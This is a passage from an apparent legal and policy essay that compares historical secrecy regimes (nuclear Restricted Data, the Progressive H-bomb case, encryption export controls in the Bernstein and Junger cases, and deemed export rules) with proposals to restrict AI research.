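Bothe was wrong about pure carbon, but he was largely right about the graphite that Germany could make. It contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and nobody in Germany knew how to remove it. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, so the German army knew of it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army judged purer graphite practically impossible to produce. Making graphite also required coke, which the steel industry badly needed.

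The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding unusually pure petroleum coke from a company in Pennsylvania and making manufacturers heat it to a higher temperature. Their first reactor ran in December 1942. Park and colleagues also think Fermi's figure of 3.0 came from errors in his experiment, since he had measured impure commercial graphite.

Withholding Fermi's measurement probably made little difference. If Fermi had published it, Bothe might have suspected boron a few months sooner but would still have lacked the coke, and Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent physicist in the German project, had already predicted the same number. Turner's plutonium paper may have been more valuable to a rival, but the Berkeley publication had already revealed part of its content.

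Wartime secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, gave the Soviets documents on the bomb. According to a passage quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American papers.

### Restricted Data and the SILEX process

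After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary scheme with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category but changed its definition slightly. Under the 1954 Act, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies it.

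Ordinarily, information is open until an official classifies it, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls. By contrast, the word "all" in the definition of Restricted Data covers information from any source, including a private citizen's own ideas. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of someone who sketches a bomb design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists.

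The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government seek a court order blocking the disclosure in advance, which would be a prior restraint.

The government has used less power over private inventors than the statute gives it. After public interest groups objected, the Department of Energy adopted a rule in 1998 that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information. The official must put the decision in writing and announce it publicly.

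The first announcement under the rule concerned SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Natural uranium consists mostly of a form that cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, so a weapons program has to concentrate the rarer form, uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992. In 1996 an American company, USEC, bought the rights to develop it further. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of it as Restricted Data. Officials feared that a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power plants would also make weapons cheaper. The owners did not object, and a company hoping to enrich uranium in the United States needs federal licenses anyway.

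Officials have recalled cases besides SILEX in which the government classified private information in this way, although SILEX is sometimes described as the only one. Secrecy News made that claim and later corrected it. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Department's classification office at the time, remembered at least one other case, involving a similar laser method. A former head of the office recalled that officials had treated some of the fusion technology of a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, to notify it once a process had been shown to work. The instruction applied to inventors only when they had a result that mattered for weapons, so it did not affect a great deal of research on lasers and chemistry.

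### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Unlike SILEX, the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* raised the question of whether the government may silence an unwilling author. The government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse. The government had never officially disclosed how the fission explosion sets off fusion, and Morland had worked out an account from interviews and unclassified publications. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he argued that citizens needed such information to form opinions about them.

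In February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The Department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. At a hearing on March 26 he proposed that a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer mediate. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction barring publication until a trial.

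In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) began from the rule that courts should presume a prior restraint unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court had said in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the movements of its troops. Warren held that technical details of the hydrogen bomb fell under the same narrow exception.

He conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it false starts. As an example, he mentioned French physicists of the late 1930s, whose equation overlooked how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. Their colleagues elsewhere took about a year to notice the error.

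The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers described past events and that publishing them mainly risked embarrassing the government. Unlike in the 1971 case, Congress had passed a law that specifically prohibited the disclosure. He added that the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb.

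Warren's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk." Wrongly stopping the article would injure freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war, which no court could undo. This reasoning can justify almost any restraint if the feared harm is large enough, so it needs some estimate of how likely the article was to cause that harm. Warren did not give one. The experts also disagreed about how much the article revealed. Hans Bethe, a leading weapons physicist, swore that scientists outside the weapons program did not know the design. In affidavits reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, others argued that many competent scientists could infer it from public sources.

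The information soon proved hard to contain. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case because an injunction could no longer protect information that others had already published. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

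In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's guesses. It also gave opponents of censorship a reason to collect and publish more information on the subject. By the late 1980s anyone could read about hydrogen bomb design in an illustrated coffee-table book.

The case ended before an appeals court ruled, so no higher court has decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise. Warren found the law clear enough and its use against the magazine constitutional, but other judges need not follow a district court's preliminary ruling. The courts also have not settled whether an author can produce Restricted Data by combining public facts into something new, as the government claimed.

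### Secret designs, skilled people and scarce material

Secret designs were probably not the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb, since a magazine was able to publish the principle and few additional countries built one. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge also matters. They write that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in an important though qualified sense "uninvent" the bomb, because a later generation would have the documents but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

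The historical evidence comes from Los Alamos. By April 1943 the physicists already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy once they had the material. An early plan for the laboratory had room for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, mold explosives without cracks, and make detonators fire at almost the same instant.

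MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers in the late 1980s. Computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced the designers' judgment, because they left out some of the physics. The designers adjusted the programs to fit the results of test explosions, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the force of the explosion came within 25% of it. After testing ended, even replacing the glue in an old weapon could alarm a design team, according to the anthropologist Gusterson (2005).

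Other cases also suggest that practice matters. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff had everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents and still needed four years to test a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project took.

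But Dennis concludes, more cautiously than MacKenzie and Spinardi, that a program without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but is unlikely to stop. Tacit knowledge can also become unnecessary. Copying DNA once required an unusually skilled technician, and now a researcher can buy a machine that does it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges, which spin gas at high speed to enrich uranium, before they discovered that sweat from assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing the rotors. Finding the cause probably took them weeks.

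In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested how far people could get without secret information. It asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They produced a credible design on paper, but MacKenzie and Spinardi could fairly answer that the experiment did not include building it.

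The uranium bomb, a simpler weapon, weakens the argument further. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without first testing the design. Dennis explains that the country could not have made enough uranium-235 for a second uranium bomb before January 1946. The supply of material was the main constraint on that weapon, and a country with plenty of highly enriched uranium needs less of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

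Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped to limit the number of nuclear states and to keep the bomb away from terrorists. But over the same decades governments also restricted and inspected nuclear material, so the small number of nuclear states could be due to either control or both. Secrecy probably helps most when it covers methods of producing nuclear material, as with SILEX. Even knowledge of such methods has leaked. A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge knowledge to Pakistan from the European company Urenco, and Iraqi engineers used an American report from 1960.

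### Paying weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced unemployment, and Western governments feared that hostile states would hire them. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It opened in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. After Russia withdrew, the center moved to Kazakhstan in the mid-2010s. The center did not forbid anyone to travel or publish, so it restricted scientists' freedom far less than an exit ban would have.

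It is hard to judge whether these programs worked. Carrigan, who reviewed the American ones, found that they were slow to find scientists new work, but the feared exodus to hostile states never came. Many former Soviet scientists emigrated, mostly to the West. The payments may have kept others at home, but Carrigan thinks there was no exodus to hostile states because countries building a bomb almost never recruit foreigners for significant work. They send their own scientists abroad to learn and then bring them back. South Africa trained five of its laboratory heads at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites by 2003.

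Western governments worried about experts leaving Russia and paid little attention to students arriving there. If Carrigan is right, they should have watched the students instead. She recommends that governments tell international inspectors more about who trains where. That would be less severe than a ban, but many students, including those who only want to run a power plant, would come under suspicion because of their nationality.

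### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, and better algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison holds in some respects, since AI developers also need a scarce physical input and engineers with practical experience. A pact among AI researchers to stop publishing would face the same problem as Szilard's 1939 plan, because one competitor that expected to lose money or credit could bring it down by refusing. An arrangement like Breit's, which protected the date of a discovery, might make such a pact easier to accept.

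The comparison is weakest on material control. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and most people have no other use for either. Chips are in computers everywhere and have many harmless uses. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs much faster than weapons designers reduced the uranium needed for a bomb. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that fission weapons had become about 100 times more efficient since 1945, which is roughly 11% a year over 45 years. Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain for language models. Secrecy about AI algorithms would therefore have to provide control that scarce material provides in the nuclear case.

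Tacit knowledge would also fade less easily in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear designers gained much of theirs from test explosions, which other countries can detect. AI researchers can practice on a few chips, and ordinary commercial work maintains their skills.

The Atomic Energy Act also came early in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had built a bomb, with help from Britain and Canada, and its government employed or paid most of the people who knew how. By the time anyone proposed similar controls for AI, companies and universities in several countries had been publishing their methods for years, and students everywhere could download them. Dangerous information is also harder to separate from harmless information in AI. A sketch of a hydrogen bomb has few peaceful uses, whereas the normalization method RMSNorm works equally well in a translation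 program and in the most capable model in the world.

The Transformer and most of its improvements would therefore already be public when a born-secret rule for AI took effect. The rule could cover only later discoveries, many of which would be small changes to methods that anyone may study. Officials would have to decide which of those changes to suppress, and do so without confirming their value. When the government took Morland's magazine to court, it confirmed the value of what he had written.

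## Encryption research: is publishing an algorithm protected speech?

An encryption algorithm scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like an improvement to an AI model, it is mathematics that a person can write down and run on an ordinary computer. Because it requires no scarce material such as plutonium, a government that wants to contain it has to control the knowledge itself. The American government tried this from the 1970s until 2000, and some of the researchers it restricted sued. Their lawsuits are the closest American courts have come to deciding whether a government may require permission to publish an algorithm.

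The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains why the NSA worried about open research on encryption. Such research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes that the agency could not break, or to notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. It might also help them attack American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030.

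### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, but disclosing the invention is a crime. The Act restricts nobody until an official issues an order, unlike the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons.

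In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. According to Wallerstein, the office gave no reason, set no end date and mentioned no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widely reported protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

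The Act's main weakness as a control on research is that it depends on patent applications, so the Patent Office has nothing to suppress when a professor publishes a method without applying for a patent. The government's other legal tool was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which treated encryption with military uses as a munition. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute by letter that papers at a coming symposium might expose it and the authors to prosecution under that law. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The institute held the symposium anyway, and some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship and cited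 a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

### Sending papers to the NSA

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1977 an officer at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment. The foundation would disregard any objection made without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. He thought publishing their results openly would seriously harm national security, and suggested they talk to the NSA about funding.

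The foundation funded both anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it circulated them to other experts for comment. Wallerstein reports that the two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

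Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find an arrangement that both researchers and the NSA could accept. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

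The group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any changes it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that officials could not separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

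By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures and had found a security problem in two. The authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, though Wallerstein does not record what the authors changed. Participation was high for a field with only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year.

The scheme probably faded because the field outgrew it. In 1982 most researchers knew one another, the NSA understood their work as well as they did, and troublesome papers were rare. Even then, the agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially since journal reviewers saw each manuscript at the same time as the agency did. It expected the risk to grow as companies drew more people into cryptography. The field did grow, and by the 1990s it was an active branch of applied mathematics with large commercial uses. The agency could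 no longer rely on personal ties and goodwill to bring in every important manuscript.

A similar scheme for AI would begin under the conditions in which this one ended, with far more authors and no agency that knows the field as well as the NSA knew codes. As early as 1982, Wallerstein doubted that the model would suit other sciences, because officials would find it much harder to judge how a single paper would affect security.

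### Snuffle, a hash function turned into a cipher

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. He built it from a one-way hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a fixed-length string and is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse.

In a cipher of this general type, the sender and the recipient share a secret key. The hash function uses the key to produce a stream of numbers that look random, and the sender combines each number with a piece of the message. Suppose the next number is 5 and the next letter is H. The sender moves five places forward in the alphabet and transmits M. The recipient uses the same key to produce the same 5, then moves five places back to recover H. An eavesdropper without the key cannot predict the 5. A real cipher applies the same principle to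 binary digits.

Bernstein was also making a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and he thought the distinction absurd because anyone could turn a published hash function into a cipher. His program did so in fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether it controlled his academic paper and his two short programs, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. In August the department ruled that Snuffle was a "defense article," which nobody could export without a license. Bernstein could not tell whether the ruling covered the paper, so in July 1993 he asked again, listing five items separately: the paper, the two programs, and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department replied that all five were defense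 articles (Judge Patel, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, 1996).

Bernstein sued in 1995. That June the department wrote that its rulings had covered only the programs and that the paper did not appear to be controlled. In July 1996 it confirmed that the paper was free of the arms export rules. The two sets of instructions counted as "technical data." Bernstein could publish or teach them, but he needed a license if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software. Bernstein, a graduate student, had official notice for nearly two years that his mathematics paper was a munition, and the government withdrew that position only after he sued.

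### The rulings, and the opinion that disappeared

The appeals court ruled that code is speech, but its opinion stood for less than five months. The case is still often remembered as having established that principle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, describes the outcome that way in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
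| Early 1996 | Judge Patel holds that the First Amendment protects Snuffle's source code |
| December 1996 | Patel holds that the State Department's licensing of such code is an unlawful prior restraint |
| Late 1996 | President Clinton moves control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which writes new rules |
| 1997 | Patel strikes down the new rules too, but her order is on hold during the appeal |
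| May 1999 | Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, uphold Patel by two votes to one |
| September 1999 | The Ninth Circuit orders a rehearing before a larger panel and withdraws the May opinion |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department loosens its rules |
| April 2000 | The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, holds in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code |

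Judge Fletcher wrote the May 1999 opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The Commerce Department's rules required a license to post encryption code anywhere on the internet that foreigners could reach. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The rules did not cover code on paper, so Bernstein could have mailed a printout of Snuffle to Paris without a license, but not a floppy disk with the same text.

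The harder question was whether code counts as expression. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a program translates it into object code, the binary digits that a computer runs. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. She had no doubt that if a government required mathematicians to get a license before publishing equations, courts would examine the requirement as a prior restraint.

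The government replied that it was regulating what code does, not the ideas it expresses. It argued that a cook has to be persuaded to follow a recipe, but source code can control a machine without informing anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone has translated it. She also thought the argument would justify too much, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and she did not think this should let the government license speech. Her example is stronger now that people direct AI models in plain English.

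Measures of how much the rules burdened researchers depend partly on who is counted. In 1992 the NSA told the reporter Joe Abernathy that it approved more than 90% of the encryption products that the State Department referred to it for export licenses. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains the agency's full written answers. That percentage excludes everyone who never applied. Fletcher cited evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves because they feared that criticizing the process would hurt their next application.

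On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case, and he withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The larger panel never ruled on the constitutional question. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they told the government where to find it. The change gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but no binding decision prevented the government from reversing it.

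### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show his students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department whether several items needed export licenses. Officials told him that four of his five programs did. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper without a license, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code.

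The trial court sided with the government, holding that the First Amendment does not protect encryption code because what the code does overshadows what it expresses. A unanimous Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*. Writing for the court, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

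Martin left the question of what code does to a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction against the speech it burdens. The government must then show that the harm it fears is "real, not merely conjectural," and that the restriction will actually reduce it. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but he did not think the evidence settled whether it did here. Because the rules had just changed, he sent the case back to the trial court.

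Martin's opinion therefore decides less than Fletcher's would have. It binds federal trial courts in only four states and leaves open whether the government can constitutionally require a license to publish source code. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

### What the encryption cases mean for AI research

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI in the same 2025 study that treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They favor restrictions, calling both classification of AI research and government approval of new models "sound policies." Most of their legal conclusions identify obstacles to such policies, so the conclusions are more credible than they would be from opponents of regulation.

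Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers write these algorithms as readable text and discuss them with one another, and universities teach many of them. Protection would probably be strongest for academic work. The AAUP, an association of university professors that supported Junger in court, also emphasized academic work. Mark and Scher think a company's research might count as a less protected kind of speech but still expect it to have some protection.

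Mark and Scher do not expect the First Amendment to protect a model's weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a reader. They compare weights to object code, which they mistakenly believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. In a footnote, Fletcher took no position on object code because Snuffle did not involve any, and her opinion is not binding anyway. The argument about weights may still be right, but that precedent does not support it. A court could also hear from researchers who exchange weights in order to study them.

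If Mark and Scher are right about both, the government could restrict the release of weights fairly freely, but the Constitution would protect the publication of methods. The government needs the law's help most with methods, because they are much harder to keep secret than weights.

Legal scholars disagree about how far First Amendment protection should reach. Mark and Scher cite Robert Bork, who argued in 1971 that it covers political speech but not scientific expression. Under that view, Congress could restrict papers on algorithms in almost any way it liked, but American courts do protect scientific speech. Robert Post warned in 2024 against protecting all speech as strongly as public debate should be protected. Scholars also disagree about text that AI models write. Peter Salib argues that it is not protected speech, while Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected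 people's right to receive even foreign propaganda.

### How the government could defend a ban on publication

If an official classified a research method and a court then forbade its author to publish it, the order would be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. They think the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Only the judge in the *Progressive* case has found that a technical article met this standard.

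Officials could point to the known effects of a hydrogen bomb. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers, and they doubted that courts would accept speculative risks, even of human extinction. The government would also struggle to show that publishing a general improvement in training would cause "direct" harm, because someone would first have to use the method to train a model, the model would have to be dangerous, and then somebody would have to misuse it or lose control of it. The government could more easily justify restricting a paper that explained how to remove a particular safeguard from an existing model.

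Licensing is easier to defend in court. Courts sometimes accept a permit requirement for speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and if a court can review their decisions. The encryption rules lacked clear standards, a firm deadline and court review. Mark and Scher recommend licensing the release of models, and they expect courts to be even more lenient if the licensing rule targets what a model does rather than the views it expresses. Courts have since upheld other restrictions on software for similar reasons, including limits on programs that defeat copy protection and on files for 3D-printed guns. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

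Those decisions give less support for restricting a research paper, which describes an idea to any reader. A gun file produces a gun when someone sends it to a 3D printer, and the people being taught in the 2010 case belonged to known violent organizations.

Congress would also have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher find no agency with authority to classify AI research or to approve frontier models. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his AI order in 2023, exists to secure supplies for national defense, so it is a poor basis for suppressing research. The Invention Secrecy Act already applies to patent applications on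 AI methods, but a researcher can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

A new agency might also be too slow. An important federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open to public comment, and another 90 days in a second review, or about eight months in addition to the time it takes to write. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given level of performance would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. Congress could do so for the rules themselves, but if it also let the agency decide on individual papers without deadlines or court review, it would recreate the scheme that Patel and Fletcher struck down.

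### The algorithms spread anyway

None of the American controls kept encryption methods secret for long. The 1977 papers appeared, the 1978 secrecy orders lasted months, and in 1992 Abernathy described RSA as the de facto standard for digital signatures. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for several years but never charged him. Because printed code was exempt, people abroad could also buy a book of code and type it in.

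The controls had more effect on products. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA delayed the use of cryptography in communications networks until the mid-1990s. Companies are easier to control than mathematicians because they need licenses to sell software worldwide and have a great deal to lose, while a mathematician can spread an idea simply by sharing it. A government that restricted AI methods might likewise be able to delay their use in commercial products for years after the methods had reached every university.

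Encryption is a much less helpful guide to how harmful such a failure would be, because the benefits of strong encryption have far outweighed the harm. It protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages, though criminals and hostile governments use it too, as the State Department had warned. Even the NSA changed its position and helped to secure private American networks from the mid-1990s, although in the 2000s it also promoted an algorithm that it could break.

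As early as 1982, Wallerstein noted that businesses would need strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could itself damage national security. Strong encryption has this benefit because a good cipher helps the person defending a message far more than the person attacking it. Better training methods for AI don't favor defense in this way, since they make a medical model and a model that designs weapons cheaper by about the same amount.

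## Export controls on teaching, hiring and publishing

The American government stopped requiring export licenses for most published encryption code in 2000, but its export law still covers unpublished technical knowledge. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, which makes weapons designs secret, the export law lets Americans use this knowledge freely and requires a license only to share certain parts of it with foreigners. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, so such a rule can determine whom a laboratory may teach and hire.

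### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and "technology." Technology means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is in a drawing, a manual or an engineer's explanation. Whether an exporter needs a license usually depends on the item's entry in the Bureau's list of controlled items and on the destination country.

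The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, the section of the regulations that defines the term, defines it to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The definition excludes object code, so a foreign engineer may be allowed to run a program but not to read its source code.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, controlled technology is released when a foreign visitor learns it by looking at a machine or a foreign colleague hears it in conversation. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer born in China has since become a Canadian citizen, describing controlled technology to her counts as an export to Canada.

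According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals," a group that includes refugees. Two graduates of the same Beijing university may therefore do the same job in California under different rules if only one has a green card.

An employer that needs a license must apply before sharing the technology. The application must describe the technology, the job and the employee's background. The Bureau can approve it, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

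### The same algorithm in a university and in a company

Few American science departments could operate if professors needed licenses to talk to foreign students. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting useful military knowledge from American campuses. They tried to restrict the flow of that knowledge, and universities resisted. President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded university research, the government should classify it.

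The exclusion now appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share results of that kind and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. If they intend to publish what they find, the export regulations do not apply to it. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research still qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Universities can also teach freely in their regular courses, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Educational information* (2013) provided.

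Suppose the Bureau added a method of training AI models to its list and required a license for China, which it has not done. An engineer who is a Chinese citizen working in the United States on a temporary visa then joins a university laboratory that invented the method and plans to publish it. Her professor could show her the formula and give her the code months before the paper appears, and neither of them would need a license.

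If the engineer instead joins a company that has found the same method and kept it as a trade secret, a colleague who writes the same formula on a whiteboard for her is treated as exporting it to China, and the company needs a license first. The law distinguishes the two cases only because the university intends to publish.

Small changes in the example can reverse the result.

| Change | Does telling her require a license? |
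|---|---|
| The university lets a sponsor veto publication | Yes |
| The company shares its secret method with the university for a joint project | Yes, because the exclusion covers the project's results but not secrets brought into it |
| The company publishes the method | No |
| The engineer becomes a permanent resident | No |

Universities can lose the exclusion without noticing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that the exclusion does not cover projects that restrict team membership by citizenship. The University of California notes that a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information can also make a license necessary again. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over such a project after he let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone contract. A jury convicted him in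 2008 under the separate rules for arms exports, and he received a four-year sentence.

The exclusion protects academic freedom well, but it makes deemed export rules a poor way to contain algorithms. A company that finds licensing too slow can publish its method, and then every laboratory in China can read it. The rules can delay the spread of a trade secret through a company's foreign staff, but they don't restrict published papers, through which most AI methods have spread.

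### American engineers in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the Bureau extended its controls beyond technology to the work Americans may do. It issued a package of chip rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later described as limiting China's access to technology that could modernize its military. One rule required a "US person" to get a license to support the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live.

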